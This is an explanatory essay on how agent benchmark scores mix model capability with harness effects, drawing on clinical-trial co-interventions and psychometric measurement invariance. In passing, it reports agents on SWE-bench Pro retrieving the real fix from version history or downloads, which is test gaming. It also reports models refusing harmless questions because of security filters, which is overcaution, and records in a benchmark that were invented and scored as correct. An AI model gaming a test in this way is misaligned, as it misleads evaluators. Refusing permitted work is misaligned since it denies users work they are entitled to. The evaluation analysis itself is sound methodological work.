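# Separating model capability from harness effects in evaluations of AI agents

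## What an agent's score is made of

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, such as fixing a software bug or searching the web for an answer. The model only reads and writes text, so it cannot open a file or run a test itself, and it retains nothing between calls. Software that engineers call the harness, or in many papers the scaffold, gives the model its instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, carries information from one call to the next and ends the run. The model is a set of trained weights that stays the same throughout a test, and an agent is one model running in one harness.

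Developers compare agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring each attempt. They usually publish the result as a single percentage next to the model's name, although the harness also affects it. Decisions depend on these percentages, including OpenAI's own decisions about safety and deployment, according to *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

### One task through the loop

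A task from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro illustrates the division of labour. The agent gets a copy of the code for Ansible, a program for administering servers, and a written description of a fault in how it handles BCrypt, a method for scrambling stored passwords. According to *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026), the relevant code ran through several layers, and the repair belonged in a low-level utility function that one of the tests called directly. Under the rule in Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a repair passes if tests that failed on the old code now succeed and tests that succeeded before still do.

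The harness first assembles the context, the text that the model will read. The designer's first choice is how much instruction to include. *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two harnesses. One has a prompt of about 200 words that specifies only the format of the answer. The other has about 2,000 words of worked examples and instructions for listing facts, planning and replanning.

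The model replies with text proposing an action, such as searching the code for "bcrypt", and the harness has to recognise a command in it. How strictly it does so is another choice. Zhu and colleagues point out that a strict harness can count a stray comma in a tool call as a failure, while a lenient one recovers the call and carries on.

Then the harness runs the command, with whatever tools its designer included. Some harnesses offer only a command line. Auggie, the agent sold by Joobandi's employer Augment Code, also has an index of the whole codebase that it can search by meaning. Joobandi says that most agents used text search, found Ansible's top-level functions and stopped there, while Auggie used the index to find the utility beneath them. A vendor picked that example, but the mechanism is plausible, because a model is unlikely to repair a function that never enters its context.

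The harness adds the command's result to the context, and the loop repeats. After enough repetitions, the accumulated text no longer fits in the context window, the most text the model can read at once, and the harness has to trim it. It may drop the oldest text, replace it with a summary, or move it to a store where the agent can retrieve it. The same model can solve a long task when the harness stores old text and fail when the harness drops it, because the dropped text included an observation the model needed.

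A harness may also repeat a failed call, ask the model to check its own patch, or stop the run at a limit. These limits vary considerably. Scale Labs allowed most models on its SWE-bench Pro leaderboard up to 250 turns, and another group of models up to 50. On *SWE Atlas*, another of its coding benchmarks, it raised the limit from 250 steps to 500 in July 2026, but only for newer models.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, sort these choices into six parts of a harness: what it lets the model observe, how it manages the context, the control loop, the available actions, the stored state, and the checks on the work. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put the loop into notation. Let $s_t$ be the full state of the run at step $t$. The model never sees $s_t$. It sees $c(s_t)$, the extract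 that the harness places in the context, and draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on that extract alone:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c(s_t))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The harness combines the action with the environment's response to form $s_{t+1}$, and so on until the end.

From this Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery from errors and coherence over long runs are properties of the harness, not the model. The notation shows only that the harness filters everything the model sees. A model that reads a failed test in its context and tries a different repair has itself recovered from the error. Developers also increasingly train planning, checking and recovery into the weights, as Guo and colleagues describe. Very plain harnesses can also do very well with a strong model. The makers of mini-SWE-agent at SWE-bench describe it as a simple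 loop with no special structure. On the revised SWE-Bench Pro V2, Scale Labs lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon in mini-SWE-agent at 99.2% and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, a much more elaborate harness from Opus's developer Anthropic, at 99.4%. Scores this close to the maximum can't reveal small differences in performance, but they do show that long coding tasks don't always need an elaborate controller.

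### The score as a function

For a fixed set of tasks, $B(M, H)$ is the share that model $M$ solves in harness $H$. A published score is the value of $B$ for one model in one harness.

A harness can add more points to one model's score than to another's, so $B$ is not simply a sum of model points and harness points, and one cannot subtract a fixed contribution for the harness. Statisticians call this dependence on the pairing an interaction. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical document released with the model, contains a small example. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, Anthropic ran three models in a harness that cleared old search results from the context, and then again with a memory tool added. Opus 4.5 rose from 67.6% to 72.9%, Sonnet 4.5 from 60.4% to 67.2%, and the small Haiku 4.5 only from 52.5% to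 54.7%. These are single runs, so the exact gains deserve little weight, but the pattern is what one would expect if a memory tool helps only models that are good enough to use it.

Even scores on the same benchmark may cover different tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* results leave out 16 of the benchmark's 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on Epoch's machines. OpenAI used 477 of the 500 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

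An agent's score also depends on the execution environment, the container or virtual machine in which the commands run. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on command-line tasks, tight resource limits caused failures of up to 13%, mostly because containers ran out of memory. Doubling the limits cut infrastructure errors to under 1%. The environment can also inflate scores. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that found the real fix in the project's version history, or could download it, until CAIS hid the history and blocked the download sites. A careful comparison keeps the environment constant and does not attribute its effects to the model or the harness.

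The other is the interface through which the harness reaches the model. Outside testers cannot access a commercial model's weights directly, so in practice the interface and its settings count as part of $M$. They can change the score. Anthropic measured 57.8% for Opus 4.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with one allowance of reasoning text and 59.3% with twice as much. Safety filters also act at the interface. On one part of SWE Atlas, Scale Labs found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused harmless questions unusually often because the questions triggered security filters, and it scored each refusal as zero.

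The terminology is inconsistent. "Harness" has an older meaning, the software that runs a benchmark by starting the containers, launching the agent on each task and applying the tests. Joobandi charts four different coding products and notes that Augment Code ran them all with an "identical harness". The benchmark software was identical, but the products are different harnesses in the newer sense. Anthropic writes of the "Terminus-2 harness, in the Harbor scaffold", while CAIS calls Terminus-2 the scaffold and Harbor the framework. Harbor runs the benchmark and Terminus-2 runs the agent, so only Terminus-2 is the $H$ in $B(M, H)$.

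### Four benchmarks

Most of the evidence about harnesses comes from a few test sets.

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 faults from real Python projects, which human annotators checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.
- SWE-bench Pro has 1,865 larger coding tasks in several languages, 731 of them public.
- Terminal-Bench sets practical jobs that an agent does through a command line.
- GAIA asks questions with short, checkable answers that take web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning to find.

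SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro have become poor measures of the best models. OpenAI abandoned Verified in February 2026 because too many of its tasks had leaked into training data, and recommended Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*). After an audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken and withdrew that recommendation. Both sets remain useful for comparing harnesses on the same tasks, since each harness faces the same broken ones.

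### Claude Opus 4.5 in several harnesses

Zhang and colleagues illustrate their case with two SWE-bench Pro scores for Claude Opus 4.5. They cite 45.9% in the shared harness of Scale's SEAL leaderboard and 55.4% in Claude Code, a gap of 9.5 points. The first score is well supported, because Scale Labs lists 45.89% from a run in a harness called SWE-agent. The second is much less reliable. They took it from Morph, a company that sells a search tool for coding agents, and a chart by Quesma (2026) marks it as self-reported. Anthropic's system card gives 52.0% but doesn't name the harness. Other testers have run the same model since.

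| Harness | Source of the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (shared) | Scale Labs | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | Joobandi | 49.8% |
| Cursor | Joobandi | 50.2% |
| Terminus-2 (shared) | CAIS | 51.4% |
| Auggie | Joobandi | 51.8% |
| Not named | Anthropic | 52.0% |
| Claude Code | Quesma, self-reported | 55.4% |

Two results for nominally the same agent, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, differ by nearly six points. Joobandi's company competes with Claude Code, so the lower figure may slightly understate its performance. Scores from the two shared harnesses also differ by more than five points, though CAIS and Scale used different environments and limits.

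Chance accounts for some of the spread. Scale reports a margin of ±3.6 points on its score, about what 731 pass-or-fail tasks would give at that success rate. The margin for the difference between two such scores, treated as independent, is about ±5.1 points. The 9.5-point gap is larger than that, but the 3.9-point gap between Scale's run and Joobandi's run in Claude Code is not. A task-by-task comparison of those two runs might show whether chance explains their gap. The harness probably does change this model's score, by somewhere between four and ten points, and the most quoted figure is at the top of that range.

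With newer models, a specialized harness does not consistently raise or lower the score. On DrugDiscoveryBench, a set of 82 tasks from early-stage drug research, Scale Labs lists GPT-6 Astra slightly higher in the plain mini-SWE-agent harness (68.7% ± 2.5) than in Codex, the harness OpenAI built for its own models (65.4% ± 1.9). On the interactive reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, the same model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and nearly 100% with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

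### Three readings of one percentage

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three ways people use the same agent score: to describe a deployed agent, to gauge the field's progress, and to describe a model. They hold that only the first use is well defined.

For someone deciding whether to buy a coding agent, $B(M, H)$ is the right quantity and doesn't need to be split into model and harness effects. It goes out of date when the model or the harness changes, and OpenAI updated Codex alongside the release of GPT-6 Astra. $M$ can also stand for more than one model. The maintainers of SWE-rebench, another coding leaderboard, suspect that Claude Code's ranking reflects the fact that it passes some actions to the smaller Haiku 4.5. Such delegation can also help. On an internal search test, Anthropic got 74.8% from Opus 4.5 alone and 87.0% when Opus directed several copies of Haiku.

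Changes in how a model is run make progress harder to measure. OpenAI notes that the best models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on the public part of SWE-bench Pro in eight months. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score when the benchmark came out. But Scale Labs now lists GPT-5 at 41.8%, in a run that used high reasoning effort and may also have allowed a different number of turns. A model that already existed could therefore gain about 18 of those 57 points. The rest surely includes a lot of real improvement in models, but the first and last scores alone cannot show how much.

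Most people read an agent's score as a measure of the model, but that reading has no definite meaning until someone chooses which harness to hold fixed. Zhu and colleagues would ask which model contributes more under a fixed harness, and treat that separately from which product works best. The answer can depend heavily on the harness. In Terminus-2, CAIS measured 51.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 37.4% for GPT-5.4 nano, one of OpenAI's smallest models. In Codex, GPT-5.4 nano reached 52.1%, level with the score that Anthropic reports for Opus from its own set-up. Anyone who calls Opus 4.5 the better coder has to explain why the Terminus-2 comparison is the fair one.

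## The harness as a co-intervention: lessons from clinical trials

A clinical trial aims to measure the effect of one treatment, but patients usually receive other care too, and that care can change the result. A co-intervention is any treatment other than the one under test. By analogy, in an agent evaluation the model is the treatment, the benchmark tasks are the patients, a solved task is a recovery, and the harness is the other care.

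### How other treatments distort a trial

Most co-interventions don't bias a comparison. *Proactive resilience programmes for improving resilience and psychological adaptation in employees*, a plan for a review of mental health programmes, considers only those that are related to the treatment received and predict the outcome. For example, a painkiller that both groups take equally often can't produce a difference between them.

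*Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* (Bührer, Del Giovane and colleagues, 2023) describes some heart medicine trials in which the groups did differ in their use of other treatments. In a trial of fenofibrate, a drug that lowers blood fats, 17% of the placebo group took statins, compared with 8% of the fenofibrate group. Statins protect the heart, so they may have hidden part of fenofibrate's benefit. In the Women's Health Initiative, a trial of hormone therapy, 23.6% of participants on placebo reported taking statins after six years, compared with 18.2% of those on hormones. The distortion can also be tiny, as in HERS, another hormone trial, where correcting for a similar imbalance changed the hazard ratio for heart disease (the rate on hormones divided by the rate on placebo) only from 0.99 to 0.96.

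Bührer and colleagues also examined 164 trials of heart drugs from leading journals. About three-quarters did not report co-interventions adequately, and those trials found benefits about 8% larger than the rest, measured as a ratio of odds ratios (95% interval 1% to 15%). This is weak evidence that co-interventions inflate results, because the imbalance in the statin examples shrinks the apparent benefit, and poor reporting may simply accompany other faults. But readers who don't know what each group received can't tell the direction of the bias. Nor can they tell how the harness affected an agent score if the harness isn't named, as with Anthropic's 52.0% for Opus 4.5.

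### Blinding, protocols and RoB 2

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial alike on average at the start, but, as *Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* points out, it can't prevent differences in care afterwards. Agent benchmarks make the starting conditions even more equal, because every model gets exactly the same tasks, but they are just as exposed to unequal treatment after that.

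Blinding keeps patients, staff or assessors from knowing who received which treatment. According to *Blinding in randomised trials* (2002), it reduces biased use of extra treatments. Their use can still differ between groups, as it did in the double-blind fenofibrate trial. The placebo group took twice as many statins, presumably because doctors saw high blood fats and prescribed for them. Similarly, a harness that retries failed calls does so more often for a model that makes more mistakes, so the same code gives a weak model more help than a strong one.

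An evaluator could blind the engineers who maintain a harness by giving the models code names while the engineers decide which bugs to fix and which prompts to reword. The engineers might still recognise a model from its writing. Drug trials have the same weakness. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains that side effects can reveal which drug a patient is taking.

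A fixed protocol is probably the more useful precaution for agents. Higgins and colleagues suggest that where blinding is impossible, as in a trial of surgery against drugs, strict criteria should stop staff from adding treatments. A harness is software, so an evaluator can freeze it far more completely than a hospital can standardise what its staff do. The protocol has to be detailed. *MedicalHarness* (2026), which compares harnesses on medical tasks, fixes the tasks, environments, model checkpoint, serving software, context window, time limit and random seeds. It treats everything that comes with a harness, including its prompts, tool formats, retries and output limits, as part of that harness. If the harness calls a model to write summaries, it must call the model under test, which rules out the suspected delegation that SWE-rebench describes in Claude Code.

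Without such a protocol, treatments with the same name can differ. The James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of fair tests in medicine, describes how British children with leukaemia did worse than American children on apparently identical treatment because British doctors were less willing to continue chemotherapy once nasty side effects appeared. Similarly, two runs of the same harness could produce different results if their turn limits differ. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) uses the term "intervention fidelity" for how closely the delivered treatment matches the planned one. The paper covers trials of how much AI helps people, where a model update or a new safety filter can change the treatment halfway through a study.

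Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, recommends the RoB 2 tool for judging finished trials. One of its five domains covers deviations from the intended interventions, and Higgins and colleagues explain that the reviewer must first choose which of two effects to assess. The effect of assignment compares everyone assigned to one treatment with everyone assigned to the other, regardless of what they went on to take. For this effect, a deviation matters only if it departs from the protocol, arises from the trial itself and influences the outcome. The effect of adherence is what the treatment does when people take it as specified. For this effect, the reviewer also asks whether both groups received important extra treatments equally.

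This choice determines how to treat automatic retries. If the goal is to compare how two models perform in the same harness, retries are part of the result. If the goal is to compare how they would perform with one attempt per call, unequal retries bias the comparison.

Higgins and colleagues also warn against analysing only the participants who followed their treatment, because people's reasons for stopping are often related to the outcome. An evaluator who discards runs that crashed on malformed tool calls makes the same mistake if the model wrote those calls.

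### Confounder, co-intervention, effect modifier, mediator

A harness can distort or shape a comparison in several ways, and the remedy differs. Epidemiologists separate four kinds of variable.

- A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. If doctors give a new drug mainly to their sickest patients, sickness affects both who gets the drug and who recovers.
- A co-intervention is an additional treatment that comes after assignment.
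- An effect modifier changes the size of the treatment's effect. A drug may work well in young patients and poorly in old ones.
- A mediator is a step through which the treatment works, as when a drug prevents heart attacks by lowering cholesterol.

Statins that a patient starts during a randomised trial are a co-intervention rather than a confounder in the strict sense, because they can't have caused the earlier assignment. A similar problem arises when an independent tester picks several models and then treats them differently. The unequal turn limits on Scale Labs' SWE-bench Pro leaderboard are an example, and the tester can remove the imbalance by giving every model the same limit.

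On a leaderboard where each lab enters its own agent, there is real confounding. The lab chooses both the model and the harness, and a lab with more money and better engineers will tend to produce better versions of both. Strictly, the lab is the common cause, and the harness is one path from it to the score:

$$\text{model} \leftarrow \text{lab} \rightarrow \text{harness} \rightarrow \text{score}$$

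Running every model in one harness blocks this path, but collecting more data of the same kind doesn't. Zhang and colleagues argue that the effects of undisclosed harnesses don't average out to zero as more benchmarks are added.

For a customer who picks Claude and therefore gets Claude Code, the harness is a mediator. The choice of model leads to the harness, which produces part of the performance. An evaluation that held the harness fixed would leave out a benefit that this customer will receive.

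In a crossed design, the tester runs every model in every harness, so the harness can't confound the comparison between models. The harness may still change how much the models differ, an interaction that epidemiologists call effect modification. Crossed experiments measure the size of that interaction.

### Four differences between two models

An estimand is the exact quantity a comparison is meant to estimate. "The difference between model A and model B" does not specify an estimand, because it could mean at least four things. The scores in this invented example are exact percentages with no noise.

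| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 62 | 66 |
| Model B | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| A's lead | +6 | −4 | +1 |

In one shared harness $h$, the difference is

$$\Delta(h) = B(M_A, h) - B(M_B, h)$$

Model A leads by 6 points in harness 1 and trails by 4 in harness 2. Both results are correct, but a tester who used only one harness would see no sign that the ranking reverses in the other.

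A's average lead across harnesses is $\sum_h w_h\,\Delta(h)$, where the weights $w_h$ add up to 1. With equal weights A leads by 1 point, but equal weights are a choice. If a share $w$ of users work in harness 1 and the rest in harness 2, weighting by users gives A an average lead of $10w - 4$, which is zero at $w = 0.4$. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem: any variance over harnesses depends on which harnesses one samples, and nobody has a standard way to sample them.

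When each model runs in its native harness, the difference in scores is $B(M_A, h_A) - B(M_B, h_B)$. If A's developer built harness 1 and B's developer built harness 2, A leads by 4. If A's developer built harness 2 and B's developer built harness 1, A scores 62 and B scores 64, so B leads by 2. The difference therefore reflects the developers' skill at building harnesses as well as the models' capability.

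With each model in its best harness, the difference is

$$\max_h B(M_A, h) - \max_h B(M_B, h)$$

and A leads by 70 to 66. Suppose somebody then builds a third harness in which B scores 72 and A scores 65. B now leads by 2, although neither model has changed. A best-harness figure therefore depends on how hard people have looked, and on their looking equally hard for both models. It also needs a date. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that studies often conflate how well people can use an AI system now with how well they will use it a few years after its release.

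The conflicting comparisons of Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.4 nano can likewise both be right, because they measure different things. The comparison in Terminus-2 measures the difference between the models in a shared harness, while the one with nano in Codex comes close to measuring the difference when each model runs in its native harness.

### Explanatory trials, pragmatic trials and poor doses

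In 1967 Schwartz and Lellouch distinguished explanatory clinical trials from pragmatic ones, and this distinction helps in choosing among these estimands. According to *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?*, an explanatory trial tests whether and how a treatment works under carefully controlled conditions. A pragmatic trial tests how well it works in routine practice.

Their example, retold in *Psychedelic-assisted therapy as a complex intervention*, is a drug that patients take for 30 days before radiotherapy to make a cancer more sensitive to it. In the explanatory trial, the control group also waits 30 days, so that only the drug differs. In the pragmatic trial, the control group starts radiotherapy immediately, as patients normally would. The drug could succeed in the first trial and fail in the second if the harm from the delay outweighed the drug's benefit.

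A shared harness is like the 30-day wait. It isolates one ingredient by imposing conditions that users might never choose. Someone who uses Claude through Claude Code, for example, has no reason to care how it performs in Terminus-2. Testing models in their native harnesses is closer to the pragmatic trial. The analogy is imperfect, because explanatory trials also try to give a treatment ideal conditions, and a model's ideal conditions might include its best harness rather than the shared one.

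A comparison can also put one side at a disadvantage. The James Lind Library's *Controlled trials are for reducing uncertainties* gives examples of this comparator bias. Some arthritis trials gave the older drug at too low a dose. Other trials compared an intravenous drug with an oral rival that patients absorbed poorly. In eight company-sponsored trials of newer schizophrenia drugs, the comparison group took a fixed high dose of the older drug haloperidol and predictably had more side effects.

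Poorly chosen doses may help explain why sponsors' drugs win so often. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) studied 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. Among the 95 with industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the test drug were about 20 times higher when its maker funded the trial (95% interval 4 to 93). They suggest unequal doses and selective publication as possible explanations but could not separate the two.

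Unequal treatment doesn't always favor the new drug. *Duration of treatment in oncology clinical trials* compared how long patients took cancer drugs when the drugs were the new treatment and when they later served as the comparator. Patients took the drug for a shorter time when it was the comparator in 11 of 23 cases, and apparently for longer in the other 12.

Testing a model with a low turn limit or an unfamiliar tool format is like testing a drug at a poor dose. A developer that compares its own model in a tuned harness with a rival's model in a plain one has the same incentive as the statin makers. A neutral tester can accidentally bias the comparison in a similar way by using a shared harness that happens to suit one model.

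A trial can miss a drug's effect if the way the drug is delivered inactivates it. In a wartime British trial, people with colds took either a solution of the drug patulin or the liquid alone. The drug showed no benefit. According to the James Lind Library, this raised a concern that the liquid had inactivated the drug, in which case over 1,000 patients would have taken part in a comparison of two inactive treatments. Tests showed that the drug had been active. An evaluator can run a similar check on a harness by feeding it actions known to be correct and confirming that it carries them out.

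Surgery is perhaps the closest parallel, since nobody can receive an operation without a surgeon. In a conventional trial, each surgeon performs both of the operations being compared. *All-arthroscopic versus mini-open repair of small or moderate-sized rotator cuff tears* explains that patients tend to do better with the operation their surgeon knows better, so the trial may partly measure the surgeons' experience. An evaluation has the same flaw if it runs every model in a shared harness whose engineers have mostly worked with one of them.

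The alternative is an expertise-based trial, in which each surgeon performs only the operation they specialise in. This resembles a native-harness comparison. *A systematic review of the use of an expertise-based randomised controlled trial* (Cook, Elders and colleagues, 2015) found 43 such trials in surgery, psychotherapy and other fields, most of them comparing substantially different treatments. The drawbacks that trialists reported also apply to agent evaluations. The specialists in one treatment may be more motivated or experienced, and they may also differ in the other care they provide. Eight of the trials partly addressed this by randomly assigning practitioners to a treatment, but AI labs are unlikely to let their harness engineers be randomly assigned in this way.

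### Models trained with their harnesses

An evaluator can run the same weights in any number of harnesses on identical tasks, whereas a patient who has taken one treatment can't return to the starting point and take another. This can still be possible when a harness is tied to one company's models. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran open models inside an unmodified Claude Code, using software they built to intercept the messages between a harness and its usual model and translate them for a different one.

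The analogy is weaker in other respects. A patient can go without a co-intervention, but a model can't attempt these tasks without some harness, so there is no bare-model score to use as a baseline. Developers also train models inside particular harnesses, and the models retain habits from that training, whereas a drug's chemistry doesn't depend on which hospital first used it.

Thangarajah and colleagues tested how much such habits matter. Their models included Qwen3-32B, an open model, and SWE-Lego, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further on records of agents working in the OpenHands harness. The table shows both models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. SWE-Lego's OpenHands score comes from its developers.

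| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| Gain from training | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |

SWE-Lego drops from 52.6% in its training harness to 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't parse the format of its tool calls. Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise drops like this one and conclude that training tied the models to one harness's conventions, since the original models' scores vary by fewer points. But Qwen3-32B, one of the original models, falls from 29.0% to 8.0%, a much larger proportional drop than SWE-Lego's from 52.6% to 37.6%.

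The training looks better in the bottom row of the table, which compares the two models within each harness. SWE-Lego gained more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, the harness it was trained in. The other three fine-tuned models in the study beat their original models in all four harnesses. Much of what these models learned evidently carries over to other harnesses, as long as the harness can parse their output.

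Other experiments found much less carry-over. In *Orchard* (2026), models solved 53.5–57.9% of coding tasks in the harness they had trained in and 19.0–28.0% in a different one. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trained a small model in harnesses that gave it little or moderate guidance, then changed the format of the tools. Success fell by 45 to 48 points, and at least three-quarters of the model's attempts failed as invalid tool calls. When the same model had trained in a more informative harness, 95.7% of its calls were valid after the change. A large drop between harnesses may therefore reflect a narrow problem with tool format more than a lack of skill at the task.

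How much a model gains from training depends on the harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites results from a training system called Polar, where the same model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its native harness, and 22.6 points in Codex. The model was probably already well adapted to Qwen Code and had more room to improve in Codex. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) changed the harness's tools while training the model. Switching to the final tools at test time added 4.8 points on SWE-bench Verified for the model trained with them, and 2.0 points for a model trained only with the original harness. The paper therefore treats the model and harness as a unit to be deployed together.

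Training a model in several harnesses seems to make its gains depend less on any one of them. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained one copy of a model in the ZeroClaw harness and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. The first copy gained 13.5 points in ZeroClaw but only 4.6 in Codex. The second gained 16.0 in ZeroClaw and 20.3 in Codex. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on a commercial model, reports that the model's performance holds up well across Claude Code, Codex and several other harnesses, with the same weights, settings and tasks. DeepSeek has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, and it may be more informative about leading models than experiments on small open ones are.

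$B(M, H)$ is still well-defined, since a finished model has fixed weights and a definite expected score in any harness that can call it. It is doubtful, though, that a single ability lies behind all those scores and that a sufficiently neutral harness would reveal it. A harness can hardly be neutral between a model trained in a very similar harness and one that wasn't. The problem may be small for models with broad training, but an evaluator has to run them in more than one harness to check.

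### Is the separation artificial?

Some readers will object that evaluators should stop trying to separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because people only ever deploy whole agents and crediting part of a score to the model is a category error. Zhang and colleagues agree that this describes deployment correctly, but reply that anyone who reads a benchmark as a ranking of models is asking about models, and that the ranking is uninformative unless they know the harness. Their reply is sound, but they write of isolating "the model contribution" as if there were only one. In the invented grid, that contribution could be +6, −4, +1 or +4, depending on the estimand.

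The objection holds for people who can't change one part without the other, such as a customer choosing between subscriptions to Claude Code and Codex. But a developer may put a new model into an existing harness and want to know what the new weights added. Thangarajah and colleagues note that organisations choose a coding harness for its cost, licence, speed or handling of private data, not because a particular open model was trained in it. A company that has settled on OpenCode would do better with the original Qwen3-32B, which scores 18.4% there, than with SWE-Lego, which scores 8.4%, unless its engineers can fix the parser first.

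## Measurement invariance: when scores from different harnesses are comparable

A crossed design lets an evaluator compare models without comparing scores from different harnesses, but most published scores don't come from crossed designs. One developer reports its model's score in Claude Code, another reports a rival model's score in Codex, and readers compare the two percentages. In psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities that can't be observed directly, the condition for making such comparisons is called measurement invariance. It holds if people of equal ability get the same distribution of scores whichever group they belong to. Psychologists check it when they want to use one questionnaire in two countries, for example, where the group is the country; in agent evaluations, the group is the harness.

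### Meredith's definition

The standard definition comes from Meredith's *Measurement invariance, factor analysis and factorial invariance* (1993). Let $X$ be a model's score, $\theta$ its ability and $h$ the harness. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability of scoring at or below any given value. Scores are invariant across harnesses if

$$F(X \mid \theta, h) = F(X \mid \theta)$$

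for every ability and every harness. Someone who already knows a model's ability could then predict its score equally well without knowing the harness.

Comparing average scores across harnesses can't show whether measurement invariance holds. If people mostly run strong models in one harness and weak models in another, the averages will differ even under perfect invariance. The averages can also be equal when invariance is violated, if the stronger models run in the worse harness.

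Evaluators of agents can guarantee equal ability by running the same weights in two harnesses, whereas psychologists have to estimate which people are equally able. Judged by this kind of comparison, invariance has probably already failed for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro. It is therefore more useful to ask how invariance fails than whether it does, because some failures rule out fewer comparisons than others.

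### Intercepts and loadings

Psychometricians often study these failures with a one-factor model, in which a single ability drives the score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write one out for personality tests, and the same equation works for harnesses:

$$X = \alpha_h + \lambda_h\,\theta + \varepsilon$$

The intercept $\alpha_h$ is the expected score of a model with ability zero, where zero is an arbitrary reference point such as the average model's ability. The loading $\lambda_h$ is the number of points that one unit of ability adds. The error $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, including run-to-run noise.

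Suppose a plain harness has an intercept of 50 and a loading of 10. A lenient harness repairs malformed commands, which raises the intercept to 60. A short-run harness also has an intercept of 50, but it stops every run early. This gives a stronger model less chance to use its advantage, so the loading falls to 5.

| | Ability | Plain (50 + 10θ) | Lenient (60 + 10θ) | Short-run (50 + 5θ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
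| Strong model | 1 | 60 | 70 | 55 |
| Weak model | 0 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| Gap | 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The gap between the two models is 10 points in both the plain and the lenient harness, so a tester who ran both models in either one would find the same difference. But the weak model in the lenient harness scores the same as the strong model in the plain one, and it would score higher if the lenient harness's intercept were 65. In the short-run harness the gap is only 5 points, and a reader who interpreted it on the plain harness's scale would think the models were half as far apart as they are.

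A harness can even reduce the loading to zero. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) report this effect in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, where an agent collects trade records from a simulated data service that produces errors and duplicates. The original harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the results itself. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model averaged 96.8.

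When the testers left those decisions to the model and checked the submitted records against the true ones, eight models' scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. The original scoring was also faulty, since it gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. But the harness alone was enough to hide the differences. In a follow-up, seven models all tied in the original harness under either scoring method.

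### Four levels of invariance

Researchers test invariance in steps, and each step requires one more part of the equation to match across groups. The tests require several scores per model, such as one per task or task type, each with its own intercept and loading.

| Level | What must match across harnesses | What an evaluator can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tasks reflect which abilities | The kinds of ability, but no numbers |
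| Metric | The above, plus loadings | Gaps between models |
| Scalar | The above, plus intercepts | Levels of ability for models from different harnesses |
| Strict | The above, plus the variance of the errors | The chance of a given score in a single run |

Configural invariance fails if a harness changes what the tasks measure. The same factual questions test memory in a harness with no tools, but largely test searching in a harness with a web browser. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, explains that scores cannot be compared when configural invariance fails. The revised ComtradeBench may have this problem. Its harness requires the model to write out the whole cleaned set of records, and Zhang, Motaali and colleagues acknowledge that the weakest models' scores reflect both bad decisions and failures to copy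 out the records.

Under metric invariance, a 10-point gap represents the same difference in ability in each harness. Metric invariance also lets researchers compare how strongly ability relates to other variables, according to *Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of stress at work. Comparing average levels between groups also requires scalar invariance. The plain and lenient harnesses in the example have metric but not scalar invariance.

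The same pattern appears among people. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) found that loadings generally matched across racial groups, but thresholds did not. A threshold is the counterpart of an intercept for answers on a rating scale. The groups' average scores could therefore differ even if their underlying attitudes were the same.

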